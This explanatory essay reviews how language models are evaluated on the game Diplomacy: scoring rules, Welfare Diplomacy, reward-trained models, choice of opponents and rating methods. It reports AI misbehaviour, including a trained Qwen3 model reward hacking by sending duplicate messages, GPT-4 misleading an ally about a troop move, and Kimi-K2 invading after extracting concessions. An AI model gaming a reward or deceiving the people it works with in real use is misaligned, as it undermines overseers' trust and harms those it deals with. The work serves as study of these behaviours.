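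The two goals also conflict less often than the betrayal example suggests. The benchmark's six opponents are all copies of Devstral-Small, a weak model, so a capable model playing France can probably take many centers from them at little risk. Each center raises its score and brings it closer to the 18 it needs to win. The goals conflict when a model must risk a secure position to win, and stronger opponents would probably force that choice more often.

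Telling the models how they will be graded would remove the mismatch, although they might then play differently. *Welfare Diplomacy* changes the game itself, so that players build up points and there is no single winner. The researchers could also keep the present prompt and report the solo rate, the survival rate and the average number of centers separately, so that readers could compare the models on the goal they were given. The 2026 conference version by Duffy and colleagues gives the object of the game as securing 18 of the 34 centers but keeps the combined score unchanged.

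### What a low score can mean

Two models with the same average score can play very differently. A model that averages 31 may be a cautious player that ends every game with six centers, or a bold one that finishes with 12 centers in three games out of four and is eliminated in 1913 in the fourth. Someone choosing a model to negotiate on their behalf would want to know which kind it is.

A model may play cautiously and hold its units because it judges an attack too risky, because it can't write a valid support order, or because nothing in the prompt encouraged it to move. The last cause may explain why, in Every's account, GPT-5 played poorly until it got a more aggressive prompt.

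An "honest" model is harder to score. Two allies who keep every promise and divide the map between them finish with 17 centers each. Solo-only scoring gives them nothing, while draw-size scoring and sum of squares give them half each. The game score gives each of them 42, one point less than a solo in the final year. But if one of them could have betrayed the other and won in 1915, it would have scored 11 points more. The game score therefore penalizes loyalty very little late in the game, but considerably more when it means passing up an early win.

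A loyal model could get the same lower score because it saw the winning betrayal and refused, because it never noticed the chance, or because it noticed but thought the attack would fail. Refusal would be interesting evidence about the model's values, but it would also mean disobeying an instruction to accept nothing short of 18 centers. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the person running the test wanted. The model's private diary might help distinguish these cases. Researchers could also replay the critical turn, point out the opportunity, and see whether the model takes it.

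Peaceful play hasn't always meant a poor result. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes Anthropic's Claude as often choosing peace over victory in the public games. Yet when Every compared mid-2025 models by having each play 20 games as France against weaker opponents, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 did best under the basic prompt. Both observations can be true, because the public games included three Claude models, Sonnet 4 among them, as well as other leading models, and the remark about peace doesn't distinguish between the Claude models. Together, the observations make it risky to read a score as a measure of either ruthlessness or restraint.

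### When an opponent wins early

The definition of the game score doesn't cover games that another power wins early while the tested model survives. Suppose Russia wins in 1915 while the tested model, playing France, still holds six centers. Because France was not eliminated, a literal reading of the formula gives it a Y_alive of 25, the full length of the game. Its center count should then come from the 1925 board, which doesn't exist because the game ended in 1915.

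The published formula allows two scores for France. If the scoring software carries France's six centers forward, France gets 31 points, the same as if it had survived to 1925 with six. If the software counts only the years actually played, France gets 21. Duffy and colleagues presumably credit a winner with all 25 years, because otherwise the bonus for an early win would only make up for the missing years, and every 18-center solo would be worth 43 points no matter when it happened. If they treat the losers the same way, France gets 31.

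Human tournaments usually spell this out, and they greatly reduce everyone else's score when one player solos. Under draw-size scoring, the losers get nothing. Under NADF's rules, each of a survivor's centers is worth four points instead of ten, and the 60 shared points are no longer awarded, so a six-center power gets 24 points instead of the 75 it would have scored on the worked board. An undated set of tournament rules, *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, treats every survivor as if the soloist had eliminated them that year. A six-center power would get 1.5 points after a solo in 1915, compared with 12.9 on the worked board.

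Penalties like these give the smaller powers a strong reason to unite against a leader, which is one of the main kinds of coalition in Diplomacy. If France gets 31 points whether or not Russia wins, a model playing France that organizes the resistance and holds Russia to 17 centers earns nothing extra unless it also gains territory. This situation may be rare in a benchmark where all six opponents are the same weak model, but it could come up often with several strong models in the game.

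## What players do when the payoff changes

Most Diplomacy scoring systems divide a fixed total, so one player's gain is the others' loss. Two groups of researchers have changed the payoff. Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues rewrote the rules in *Welfare Diplomacy* so that all seven players could do well together, then had unmodified language models play. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary rules in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and trained a model on the game, rewarding it mainly for capturing centers.

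### A game that pays for disarming

In Welfare Diplomacy, every power gains one point each Winter for each center it owns and loses one for each unit it has on the board. Players may disband units that their centers could support, and may build them again in a later Winter. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

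Mukobi and colleagues give an example position from Fall 1903 in a game that runs to the end of 1910. Germany has four centers and two units, with eight Winters still to come. A table shows what Germany could earn from then on, assuming nobody attacks it. In the war plans, Germany builds two more units in Winter 1903, captures other players' centers in Fall 1905 and disbands all its units that Winter.

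| Germany's plan | Points, 1903–1910 |
|---|---|
| Keep two units | 16 |
| Disband both units at once | 32 |
| Go to war and capture one center | 30 |
| Go to war and capture two centers | 36 |
| Go to war and capture four centers | 48 |

War has a higher payoff than disarming once it captures two supply centers. But the victims can build new units that same Winter if they still own an empty home center, and Germany has just disbanded its army, so whether war is the better choice depends on whether they fight back.

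Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can hold on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral center, and everyone disbands their units in an agreed year. If somebody cheats, the rest rearm and seize the cheat's centers. In a ten-year game, each player earns 20 points if they all disarm in the first year and 11 if they wait until the last, but disarming early requires players who are ready to punish cheating. The plan can break down if they choose the eighth year, because a cheat has time to grab centers and the others don't have time to take them back. The researchers expect something similar on the full map but haven't proved it.

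### How the models played

Six models played, all from 2023 or earlier and many generations behind the models of late 2026. They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. In each game, one model held all seven seats. The games lasted ten game years with three rounds of messages per turn, and cost limited the researchers to five games per model.

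Cooperation was measured with Nash welfare, the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average points per year. If the players divide the 34 centers as evenly as possible and disband all their units after the first year, six of them average 5 points and one averages 4. That gives the highest possible score, about 4.84. If one player averages 16 and the other six average 3, the total is the same but the score drops to about 3.8. If any player averages zero, the score is zero.

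GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also beat a program that picked its orders at random. Most of the other models did no better than the random program, and Claude Instant did worst. Welfare tended to rise with more rounds of messages and fell considerably with none.

All the models ended up with fewer centers than the best plan would have given them, and the position from Fall 1903 shows how that can happen. Six centers were still neutral. France had an army next to Spain and a fleet next to Portugal, so it could have taken both that turn without entering anyone's territory and earned 16 extra points by the end of the game. Instead, France announced that the army would stay put and the fleet would sail to the North Atlantic.

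This looks a lot like the passivity that Duffy and colleagues later found in the standard game. When a game rewards players for not fighting, a model that habitually orders its units to hold can look cooperative.

### GPT-4 under two payoffs

GPT-4 played standard Diplomacy differently from the welfare version. In the five welfare games that Mukobi and colleagues read through, it collected neutral centers, soon began disbanding units and never rearmed. It rarely tried to enter another player's territory and didn't propose alliances against anyone. When Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, Austria gave way as soon as Turkey objected.

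In the standard games, GPT-4 planned attacks on third parties and supported its allies into occupied provinces, always describing these moves as defensive. Germany told France that it would take Brest, a French home center, for its own security. Austria assured Russia that its army was leaving Galicia to create a demilitarized zone, but ordered a second army in.

Players also captured centers from each other far more often in the standard game, although GPT-4 remained peaceful compared with human players.

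The two games differed in wording as well as payoff. The prompt for the welfare game suggested that a player with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some units, so GPT-4 may partly have been following that suggestion. Mukobi and colleagues removed the hint in one version and renamed the Welfare Points "Oppression Points" in another. But they ran the full set of these tests only on Claude Instant, which scored below random play with every prompt, so the tests don't show how much the wording affected GPT-4.

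### One aggressor among peaceful players

The researchers then added an aggressor to the game. It begins by playing exactly like GPT-4. After three years, or sooner if the other players are down to ten units between them, a second program takes over its moves. This program learned no-press Diplomacy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Once the aggressor owns more than ten centers, or only two years remain, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disarms and collects points.

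A lone aggressor profited at the other players' expense. Two aggressors together took more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful one gained less than a lone aggressor did.

The victims' messages and private reasoning show how little they resisted. England had no units left after Germany captured one of its home centers, but still found it "heartening" that Germany was upholding its non-aggression pacts. Austria noticed Germany's aggression and disbanded its last unit anyway. Turkey lost every center to Russia and concluded that it had "maximized" its welfare points.

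It's hard to know how much an aggressor can expect to gain. Mukobi and colleagues tried five lone aggressors in one game each and reported the best result. Luck probably inflated that result, but a better-designed aggressor might have gained more. Language models prompted to exploit the other players did much worse than the specialized program, so at the time a language model on its own was a weaker threat.

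The peace among copies of GPT-4 therefore differed from the peace in the proof, because no copy was ready to punish a cheat. In self-play, a player that always disarms scores the same as one that disarms but would fight back if attacked, so the difference shows only against an aggressor. The researchers also consulted human Diplomacy players, none of whom had tried the new rules. These players thought it extremely unlikely that all seven powers would agree on peace early and stick to it, and they still expected stabs near the end.

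There is little later evidence. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) uses the game mainly to study translation. Seven copies of Gemma 4 31B, a much newer model from Google, played four-year games with five rounds of messages per phase. They achieved higher welfare when they could exchange real messages than when they played in silence or received random ones, which agrees with the 2023 result. But these games had no aggressor, and nobody seems to have published the test with an aggressor on a current model.

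*GT-HarmBench* (2026) offers a hint from much simpler two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each played only once. Recent models reached the best joint outcome less often when paired with a different model than with a copy of themselves, by an average of 6 points. Most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

### Training a model to play for centers

Unlike Mukobi and colleagues, who changed the game but not the models, Yan and colleagues trained a model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B. They trained it in Duffy and colleagues' harness with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model play the same situation several times and compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to repeat its choices from the better attempts and less likely to repeat those from the worse ones.

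If three attempts earn 6, 4 and 2, for example, the average is 4, so GRPO makes the choices in the first more likely and those in the third less likely, and leaves those in the second unchanged. Yan and colleagues ran the training twice, each time for 25 steps, with eight groups of 16 games per step. The 6,400 games cost about $30,000 in total.

One run improved, while the other stalled because its model never learned to call the software tool required to end each phase. In the successful run, the model began calling the tool correctly around step 6, and the two runs' rewards separated around step 9. Someone who saw only the reward curves might have mistaken the gap for a difference in strategy.

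The reward had four parts:

- The model earned 1.0 for each center it gained and lost 1.0 for each center it lost.
- It earned 0.2 for each center it held above its starting number.
- It earned 0.02 for each message during a movement phase and lost 0.05 for each message during a retreat or build phase.
- It lost 0.1 for each malformed tool call.

Games lasted ten phases. If build phases count towards the ten and nobody has to retreat, a game runs from Spring 1901 to Spring 1904, with seven movement phases and three Falls in which centers can change hands. The model could take up to 40 turns per phase, so even at one message per turn it could send 38 and have two turns left to submit its orders and end the phase. The table shows what different behavior would earn over such a game. Yan and colleagues don't specify whether the model received the 0.2 bonus once or in every phase, so the table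 includes both versions.

| Behavior | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gain one center each Fall and keep all three | 3.0 |
| Bonus for those centers, paid once at the end | 0.6 |
| Bonus for those centers, paid every phase | 3.6 |
| Send each of the six other powers one message in every movement phase | 0.84 |
| Send 38 messages in every movement phase | 5.32 |
| Keep every promise | 0 |
| Break every promise | 0 |

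Normal negotiation earns less reward than a single center, but sending a flood of messages earns more than five centers do before the bonus. The model can capture centers while sending the messages, so it gets the highest reward by doing both.

If the bonus comes every phase, capturing a center early also earns much more than capturing it late. A center captured in Fall 1901 and kept earns 2.8, while one captured in Fall 1903 and kept earns 1.6.

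The reward has no term for honesty, so a betrayal increases the reward if it wins a center. By Fall 1903 it is also safe, because the game stops before the victim can take the center back. In a full game, a player who breaks a promise in 1903 may have the victim as a neighbor for another twenty game years. Training on these short games gives a model no signal that a good reputation is useful later.

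### Duplicate messages and royal titles

The model in the successful run started sending duplicate messages. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. More surprisingly, the model also started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues suggest that the habit spread from messages to a similar action.

The model also issued more ultimatums, proposed more formal non-aggression pacts and tried harder to unite other powers against a common enemy. It increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain", and it took to writing like an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon. It also switched more often into languages such as French and Italian and produced more garbled text.

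The reward didn't include anything about Napoleon, but GRPO strengthens everything the model did in a good game, whether or not it helped, so some of these habits may have been reinforced by accident. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, whereas CICERO's planner had a term that kept it close to human play. The ultimatums may have helped the model win centers, or they may have appeared in games that were going well for other reasons. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test most questions of cause and effect.

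### Explanations that sounded right

Yan and colleagues used two methods to explain how the model changed during training. In the first, language models summarized the games and proposed trends. In the second, the researchers ran the transcripts through a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into many small features. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training and grouped the related ones.

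Three developers of the training environment rated the explanations without knowing where each one came from. They preferred the ones based on summaries and judged them helpful 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the ones based on grouped features.

The researchers then tested whether the explanations helped judges tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. When the judges were language models, only 3 of the 14 explanations based on summaries made a significant difference, compared with 26 of the 29 based on grouped features. When the judges were 32 human volunteers, 8 of 18 explanations improved their accuracy and 10 made it worse.

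One of the failures was the claim that the model became more deceptive, for instance by proposing peace just before it attacked. The claim didn't significantly help the language-model judges, and the volunteers did 23 percentage points worse with it than without it.

The deception claim may still be true. Volunteers gave only about eight answers for each explanation, and a 250-token excerpt will often leave out either the promise or the orders that broke it. But the study shows that knowledgeable people can find an explanation of a model's behavior convincing even when it doesn't help them recognize that behavior.

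### A prompt built from the training run

Some of the explanations may have had practical value. Yan and colleagues added ten of the behaviors that grew during training, with three examples of each, to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average game score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. If the games used Duffy and colleagues' usual settings, a player who survives to the end without a solo win scores at most 42, so France must have won some games outright with the new prompt. The results also became much less consistent, with the spread of scores rising from 2.24 to 8.06.

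The evidence for the gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. Yan and colleagues report ten games with each prompt, but that p-value fits 20 games with each. With ten, the p-value is slightly above 0.05 if the reported spreads are standard deviations.

The new prompt also mixed tactics with diplomacy. One of its examples gives a complete French opening, in which the army in Paris moves to Burgundy with support from Marseilles and the fleet sails for the Mid-Atlantic. The model may have improved because it negotiated more forcefully or because it copied good moves, and a test of all ten behaviors at once can't separate these two explanations.

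### Whether betrayal is a trait of the model

Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises in eight games per model and found clear differences. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest. They suggest that how each model was built or trained may explain this better than its general ability does. They may be right, but every model in their comparison was playing for the same 18 centers. GPT-4 kept the peace when disarming earned points, but misled Russia about Galicia when only conquest counted. A record of betrayal in one game is evidence of how a model plays for those stakes under those instructions, not of a fixed trait.

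Models differ even when the payoff is the same. Under the welfare rules, GPT-4 disarmed steadily, whereas Llama 2 captured no new centers and swung between disbanding and rebuilding its units. Each model may have its own stable way of responding to incentives, but a test with only one payoff can't show it.

Researchers could test whether a model's honesty depends on the payoff by replaying a saved position with identical wording and changing only the number of points a betrayal would earn. If the model kept its promise even when breaking it would earn many points, that would be much better evidence of honesty than keeping every promise in a game where betrayal had no advantage.

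## How the choice of opponents changes the result

A Diplomacy score depends on who held the other six seats. Researchers fill those seats in four main ways:

- In self-play, one model holds all seven seats.
- In a one-against-six design, the tested model holds one seat and six copies of a fixed opponent hold the rest.
- In a six-against-one design, copies of the tested model hold six seats and a single outsider holds the last.
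- In a mixed field, the organizers draw seven players from a pool for each game and rotate the countries, since some are easier to win with than others.

### Why self-play can't rank models

If a scoring rule divides one point among the seven players in each game, the average score is 1/7, or 14.3%. In self-play, the same model plays all seven positions, so it always averages 14.3%, whether it plays well or moves at random.

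A scoring rule with a variable total doesn't solve the problem. When seven copies of one model play each other, their average under Duffy and colleagues' game score mainly measures how peaceful the games were. The average is 29.9 points if all seven survive to 1925 and own every center between them, but 25.6 if three of them lose their last center in 1915. A model with the lower average may well be the better player, since it can eliminate a neighbor.

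Self-play is still an easy way to study how often a model writes invalid orders, or whether its copies cooperate when the payoff rewards it, as in *Welfare Diplomacy*. To compare the strength of two models, researchers have to test them against opponents other than their own copies.

In the six-against-one design, even if the outsider scores nothing, the six copies average only 16.7% each, which looks like a narrow win. The outsider's own score is more informative.

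### An agent that played well only with its own kind

The clearest demonstration of the problem predates the language-model experiments. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained entirely through self-play, without any human games. After DORA had beaten top humans in the two-player version, the researchers trained a DORA agent for the seven-player no-press game. They tested it against DipNet and SearchBot, two earlier programs built on human games, and HumanDNVI-NPU, which began with human games and then improved through self-play.

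The table gives the sum-of-squares score of a single copy of each program against six copies of another.

| Single player | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

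One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, about two standard errors below an even share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA looks slightly weaker than SearchBot in the first setup and far stronger in the second.

The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. Against six DipNets, SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA. Against six copies of HumanDNVI-NPU, DORA scored about four times as much as SearchBot, though both did badly.

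Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that DORA had settled into an equilibrium of its own. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone, and Diplomacy seems to have many. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, England has one in Ruhr, and both want to force the German army out of Munich. In one community of players, the army in Burgundy always attacks and the one in Ruhr supports it. In another, the roles are reversed. Either convention works when both players follow it. But if France comes from the first community and England from the second, both armies attack without support and Germany keeps Munich, even though each player correctly followed their own community's convention.

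A second experiment counts against the simpler explanation that DORA was just stronger than SearchBot and had some particular weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again from a different random starting point and played the two versions against each other. One copy of the first scored 7.5% against six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first. If strength were all that mattered, at least one of them should have reached 14.3%. An agent evidently does much worse when it doesn't share the majority's habits, even when it learned the game by the same method.

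More self-play can also make an agent play worse against opponents it didn't train with. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. The researchers got their best results by stopping training early.

All these games were no-press. Language models can discuss who attacks and who supports, so they may adapt to strangers more easily than DORA did. But conversation also relies on conventions, which models may not share. For example, one model may treat "let's keep things calm in the Alps" as a firm promise, while another treats it as a pleasantry.

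### The same programs among humans

DORA later played people in a 200-game tournament described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Each game had one program and six humans. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. A new agent, Diplodocus-High, came first with 27%. Like DORA, it learned through self-play, but its training kept its play close to human habits, much as CICERO's planner did.

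The same researchers ran games among programs, filling each of the seven seats at random from a pool. DORA again scored 13%, but SearchBot scored only 7%. Yet in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), SearchBot had ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on webDiplomacy. The two programs played different groups of humans, so their ranks aren't directly comparable, but results from a pool of programs would have been a poor guide to which one did better with people.

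Another program, BRBot, had learned to exploit a model that imitated human players. It scored 23% in the human tournament, where Diplodocus scored 26% to 27%, a difference within the error margins. In the pool of programs, where its opponents did not play like humans, BRBot scored 18%, far behind Diplodocus's 28% to 29%.

### Six weak opponents

Duffy and colleagues used the one-against-six design to benchmark mid-2025 models, with Devstral-Small in the other six seats. They held the opponents constant to reduce the large variation between games. Using a small model for the opponents also kept the cost to $15 to $250 per tested model.

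Even against weak opponents, models get different scores. These scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, so the benchmark measures some general ability. But the top five models all scored between 39.0 and 41.2, and a few more centers taken from weak neighbors would be enough to change their order.

The bigger problem is that a model playing against Devstral-Small gives up little by ignoring diplomacy and simply attacking. Devstral-Small's orders fail fairly often, so an alliance with it is worth less than one with a competent power. It also seems unlikely to organize five other countries against a leader, or to talk a strong model out of a supply center. A model could therefore score well against Devstral-Small and still play badly when a good negotiator puts pressure on it.

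Uniform opponents can also let a model win with a single tactic. If one form of threat works on Devstral-Small, it probably works on all six opponents. In a mixed field, the model would have to notice, for example, that Italy responds to threats and Austria to flattery.

The published table of scores also has no entry for Devstral-Small playing France against six copies of itself. That result would provide a benchmark for an average player, which the game score otherwise lacks. Under a rule that divides one point among the seven players, the obvious benchmark is 14.3%.

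Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that their small opponent models may not represent the full range of strategic play, and suggest adding humans and more varied models.

### Two games by Kimi-K2

Duffy and colleagues describe two games that suggest how much an opponent can matter. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In Fall 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice, and threatened to take Munich, Venice and Trieste if it refused. Under the deal, a French army would also move to Tuscany, next to Rome. Italy complied fully. In Spring 1908, France invaded anyway, and wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome.

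In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. In Fall 1903, Russia demanded Constantinople, a Turkish home center, in return for a ceasefire. Turkey agreed, although it could still have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople and then attacked Ankara. By Fall 1905, Turkey had one unit left, and Russia asked it to disband that unit in exchange for an "honourable exit". Turkey accepted and also shared intelligence about Italy's plans.

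Duffy and colleagues think Kimi-K2 was somehow assessing its opponents and adapting to their strength. They picked these two games to illustrate the pattern, so the evidence is anecdotal, and other explanations also fit. The printed prompts identify players by country, not by model, so Kimi-K2 could only have judged o3 by its messages and moves. Kimi-K2 also held a commanding position in the first game and a threatened one in the second. Perhaps it bullies when it is ahead and gives in when it is behind, regardless of the opponent. Researchers could check by replaying Fall 1903 with Devstral-Small as Russia, making the same demand from the same position.

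### Seven characters, one model

A population of agents can look diverse when it isn't. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a Diplomacy variant set in China's Warring States period. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from early 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken. The map has 46 territories, 27 of them supply centers. A state wins by holding 14 centers, or by holding the most after 20 rounds.

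Each copy received a persona based on historical and philosophical sources. For example, Qin was Legalist and good at attacking, while Yan was Confucian and good at defense. Chan varied only the prompt for Han, the smallest and weakest state. In most conditions, Han had to interpret a reading from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese divination text, or a spread of Tarot cards before giving orders. After each game, every state recorded lessons for later games in the same condition.

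| What Han received | Games | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strategic questions (control) | 11 | Yan won 7 |
| *I Ching* readings | 10 | Yan and Chu won 4 each |
| Tarot readings | 10 | Qin won 5 |
| *I Ching* readings with scrambled English commentary | 10 | Qi won 5 |
| *I Ching* readings during games only | 10 | 6 draws |
| *I Ching* reflection between games only | 10 | 3 draws, and Qi won 3 |

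Han never won, but the winners differed across the first four conditions more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.001). One small change to the weakest player's prompt might have affected the whole game.

The evidence for that is weak, because each condition was a single campaign with a continuous memory. If the states learn in the second game that Yan is safe to leave alone, they can carry that lesson into the next eight. The ten games are then closer to one long history than to ten separate trials, but the p-value was calculated as if they were separate. Chan acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the prompt from differences between campaigns, and those differences were large. In four campaigns with the same *I Ching* prompt, the share of games in which Chu broke into Qin's home territory ranged from 40% to 100%. A control campaign of similar length gave a similar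 rate. When Chan tested Han on 40 saved positions without any memory, the readings made no clear difference to how often it held its units.

The study is more informative about how copies of one model behave together. Under every condition, about 76% to 91% of Han's messages proposed peace or an alliance, and Han kept 96% to 100% of its peace promises. Despite the study's seven philosophies, around 70% of all pairs of states in its Warring States simulation formed cooperative ties in each game.

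The personas may still have affected play, but each one stayed with the same state, so Yan's wins could have come from its defensive character or its position on the map. The friendliness is also hard to interpret, because copies of one model probably have similar standards for what makes an offer reasonable and when a promise is binding. A copy that predicts its neighbor will act as it would is usually right, but trust based on that similarity may not hold with a different model. Shared habits can also hide weaknesses. In the control games, 44% of Han's orders were holds, which equally cautious neighbors would not punish.

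It's also possible that Opus 4.6 keeps its promises to everyone. Chan's games don't show which explanation is right because the same model played every seat. Chan ranks this as the first limitation to fix. The obvious test is to leave Han as it is and have different models play the other six states.

### Turning a mixed field into a ranking

In a mixed field, a plain average is unfair to a player who happened to draw strong opponents. Elo ratings, which come from chess, try to correct for this. Each player has one number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

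chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. The ratings are chosen to best fit all the results, so beating a highly rated player counts for more than beating a weak one.

Elo was designed for two-player games like chess, so it needs adapting for Diplomacy, which has seven players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) ranks the seven players of each game by their final center counts and treats the ranking as 21 matches, one for each pair. The 2022 tournament with Diplodocus used a version of Elo for several players that also corrected for the country each player drew.

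Scoring a Diplomacy game as a set of pairwise results loses information. A player who always finishes third beats four opponents and loses to two, winning 67% of its pairs, while a player who wins solo half the time and finishes last the other half wins only 50%. Pairwise Elo therefore rates the first player higher. Sum-of-squares scoring favors the second, who averages at least 50% of the points, whereas third place earns 10.6% when the supply centers are split 12, 12, 6 and 4.

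*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* tested several ranking methods on 31,049 human games from webDiplomacy, using most of the games to rank the players and 3,000 to check the ranking. Ranking players by how often they finished in the top two or three predicted results better than Elo. So did Copeland's method, which credits players for each rival they beat more often than they lose to. But the 52,958 players averaged only about four games each, so the result might not hold for a dozen models that play each other constantly. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) uses the same games to look for the ranking that disagrees least, on average, with the finishing orders.

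All of these methods produce a single ranking, which can't describe players whose strength depends on whom they face. Elo corrects for how strong the opponents are but not for how they play. For example, no single pair of ratings for DORA and SearchBot could fit their results against both DipNet and HumanDNVI-NPU.

Cycles make this worse. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, in two-player games for simplicity. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so Elo rates them equal and wrongly predicts an even match between A and B. If someone then enters a second copy of B, A has two opponents it usually beats and its win rate rises to 57%, while C has two it usually loses to and its win rate falls to 43%. A now ranks first and C last, though none of them plays any differently. A developer who entered several versions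 of one model in a league could unintentionally move other companies' models up or down in this way.

Equilibrium ratings are meant to prevent this. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, first find a mix of strategies that nobody has a reason to abandon, then rate each strategy by its average score against the opponents it would meet in that mix. In the example, A, B and C each make up a third of the mix and all score 50%, a three-way tie, which is the right result for a cycle. If a second copy of B enters, the two copies share B's third and the ratings stay the same.

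For games with more than two players, Marris and colleagues recommend a type of equilibrium that lets players coordinate their choices. This type suits a game of alliances better than an equilibrium in which each player chooses independently.

With these ratings, a strategy that never appears in the mix has no defined score unless the researchers adjust the method, so a weak model may drop off the list. The ratings can still shift when a new kind of player is added. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied a related method to eight programs that played 54 Atari games, and the method based its ranking on only four of the games. When the researchers added human scores and a random player, the method again chose four games, but only one was the same, and the group tied for first place changed.

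Equilibrium ratings also need results for many combinations of players. With 12 models, there are about 36 million ways to fill Diplomacy's seven seats, or 31,824 if it doesn't matter who plays which country. Duffy and colleagues' table covers 240 games, 20 for each of 12 models, all against the same six opponents.

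## Separating tactical skill from negotiating skill

A ranking can show which player does best without showing why. A power that takes Munich with two of its own armies doesn't need England's help, so it gains the center however good or bad its messages are. On the final board, it looks the same as a power that persuaded England to support the attack.

Researchers have four main ways to find out how much the talking contributes:

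- They can switch off messages for some players and see whether those players do worse.
- They can replace real messages with random ones, or cut them down to the moves they mention.
- They can give every player the same program for choosing orders and change only the negotiator.
- They can have the same players play both with and without press.

### CICERO among its own copies

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of CICERO held all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could talk and the other four played without messages. The three talkers used one of these channels, for 60 games each:

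- Full English, as in the original CICERO.
- Game actions only. A parser turned each message into a notation that records who intends to do what, and only messages it could read this way went through.
- Random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year so that they looked a little more plausible.

Each game stopped after 14 movement turns, or seven game years. Because country and channel varied at once, the researchers then used a regression to estimate how many centers a copy gained from each.

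Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centers (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best message channel, which was limited to game actions, added only 0.2 centers over random messages (-0.5 to 0.9). Full English did no better, so what people say in Diplomacy beyond their moves seems to have added nothing measurable here.

On these estimates, the country a player was assigned mattered 14 times as much as being able to talk. That ratio is uncertain, because the true benefit of talking could be anywhere from zero to 0.9 centers. At 0.9, the country would matter only about three times as much, and talking would be a substantial advantage, since the average power holds 4.9 centers.

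Talking also had little chance to help in this setup. A copy that could talk had only two others to talk to, so any given neighbor had a one-in-three chance of being able to answer. In one record that Wongkamjan and colleagues print, the talkers are France, Germany and Turkey, and Turkey starts far from the other two. Copies of the same program can also predict each other fairly well without talking, so a message may only confirm what the recipient already expected. Conversation also affects CICERO's own orders less than its forecasts of what other players will do.

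The reported effects also come from comparing real messages with random ones, not with silence. If random messages did some harm, for example by confusing the recipient's forecasts, this comparison would slightly overstate the benefit of real messages.

The experiment is good evidence that CICERO's messages did little to improve its results in games against copies of itself. It is weaker evidence about games with people, or about a general language model, which reads the conversation and writes the orders itself.

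### CICERO against people

The same researchers also ran 24 games with human players. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four humans, and CICERO filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human and 99 CICERO seats. Unlike the players in the 2022 league, these players knew beforehand that they would face a computer.

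CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance of winning. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time. CICERO was very probably the better player, though by less than its win record suggests.

The table shows the average number of centers at the end of the game.

| Country | Human players | CICERO | CICERO's lead |
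|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

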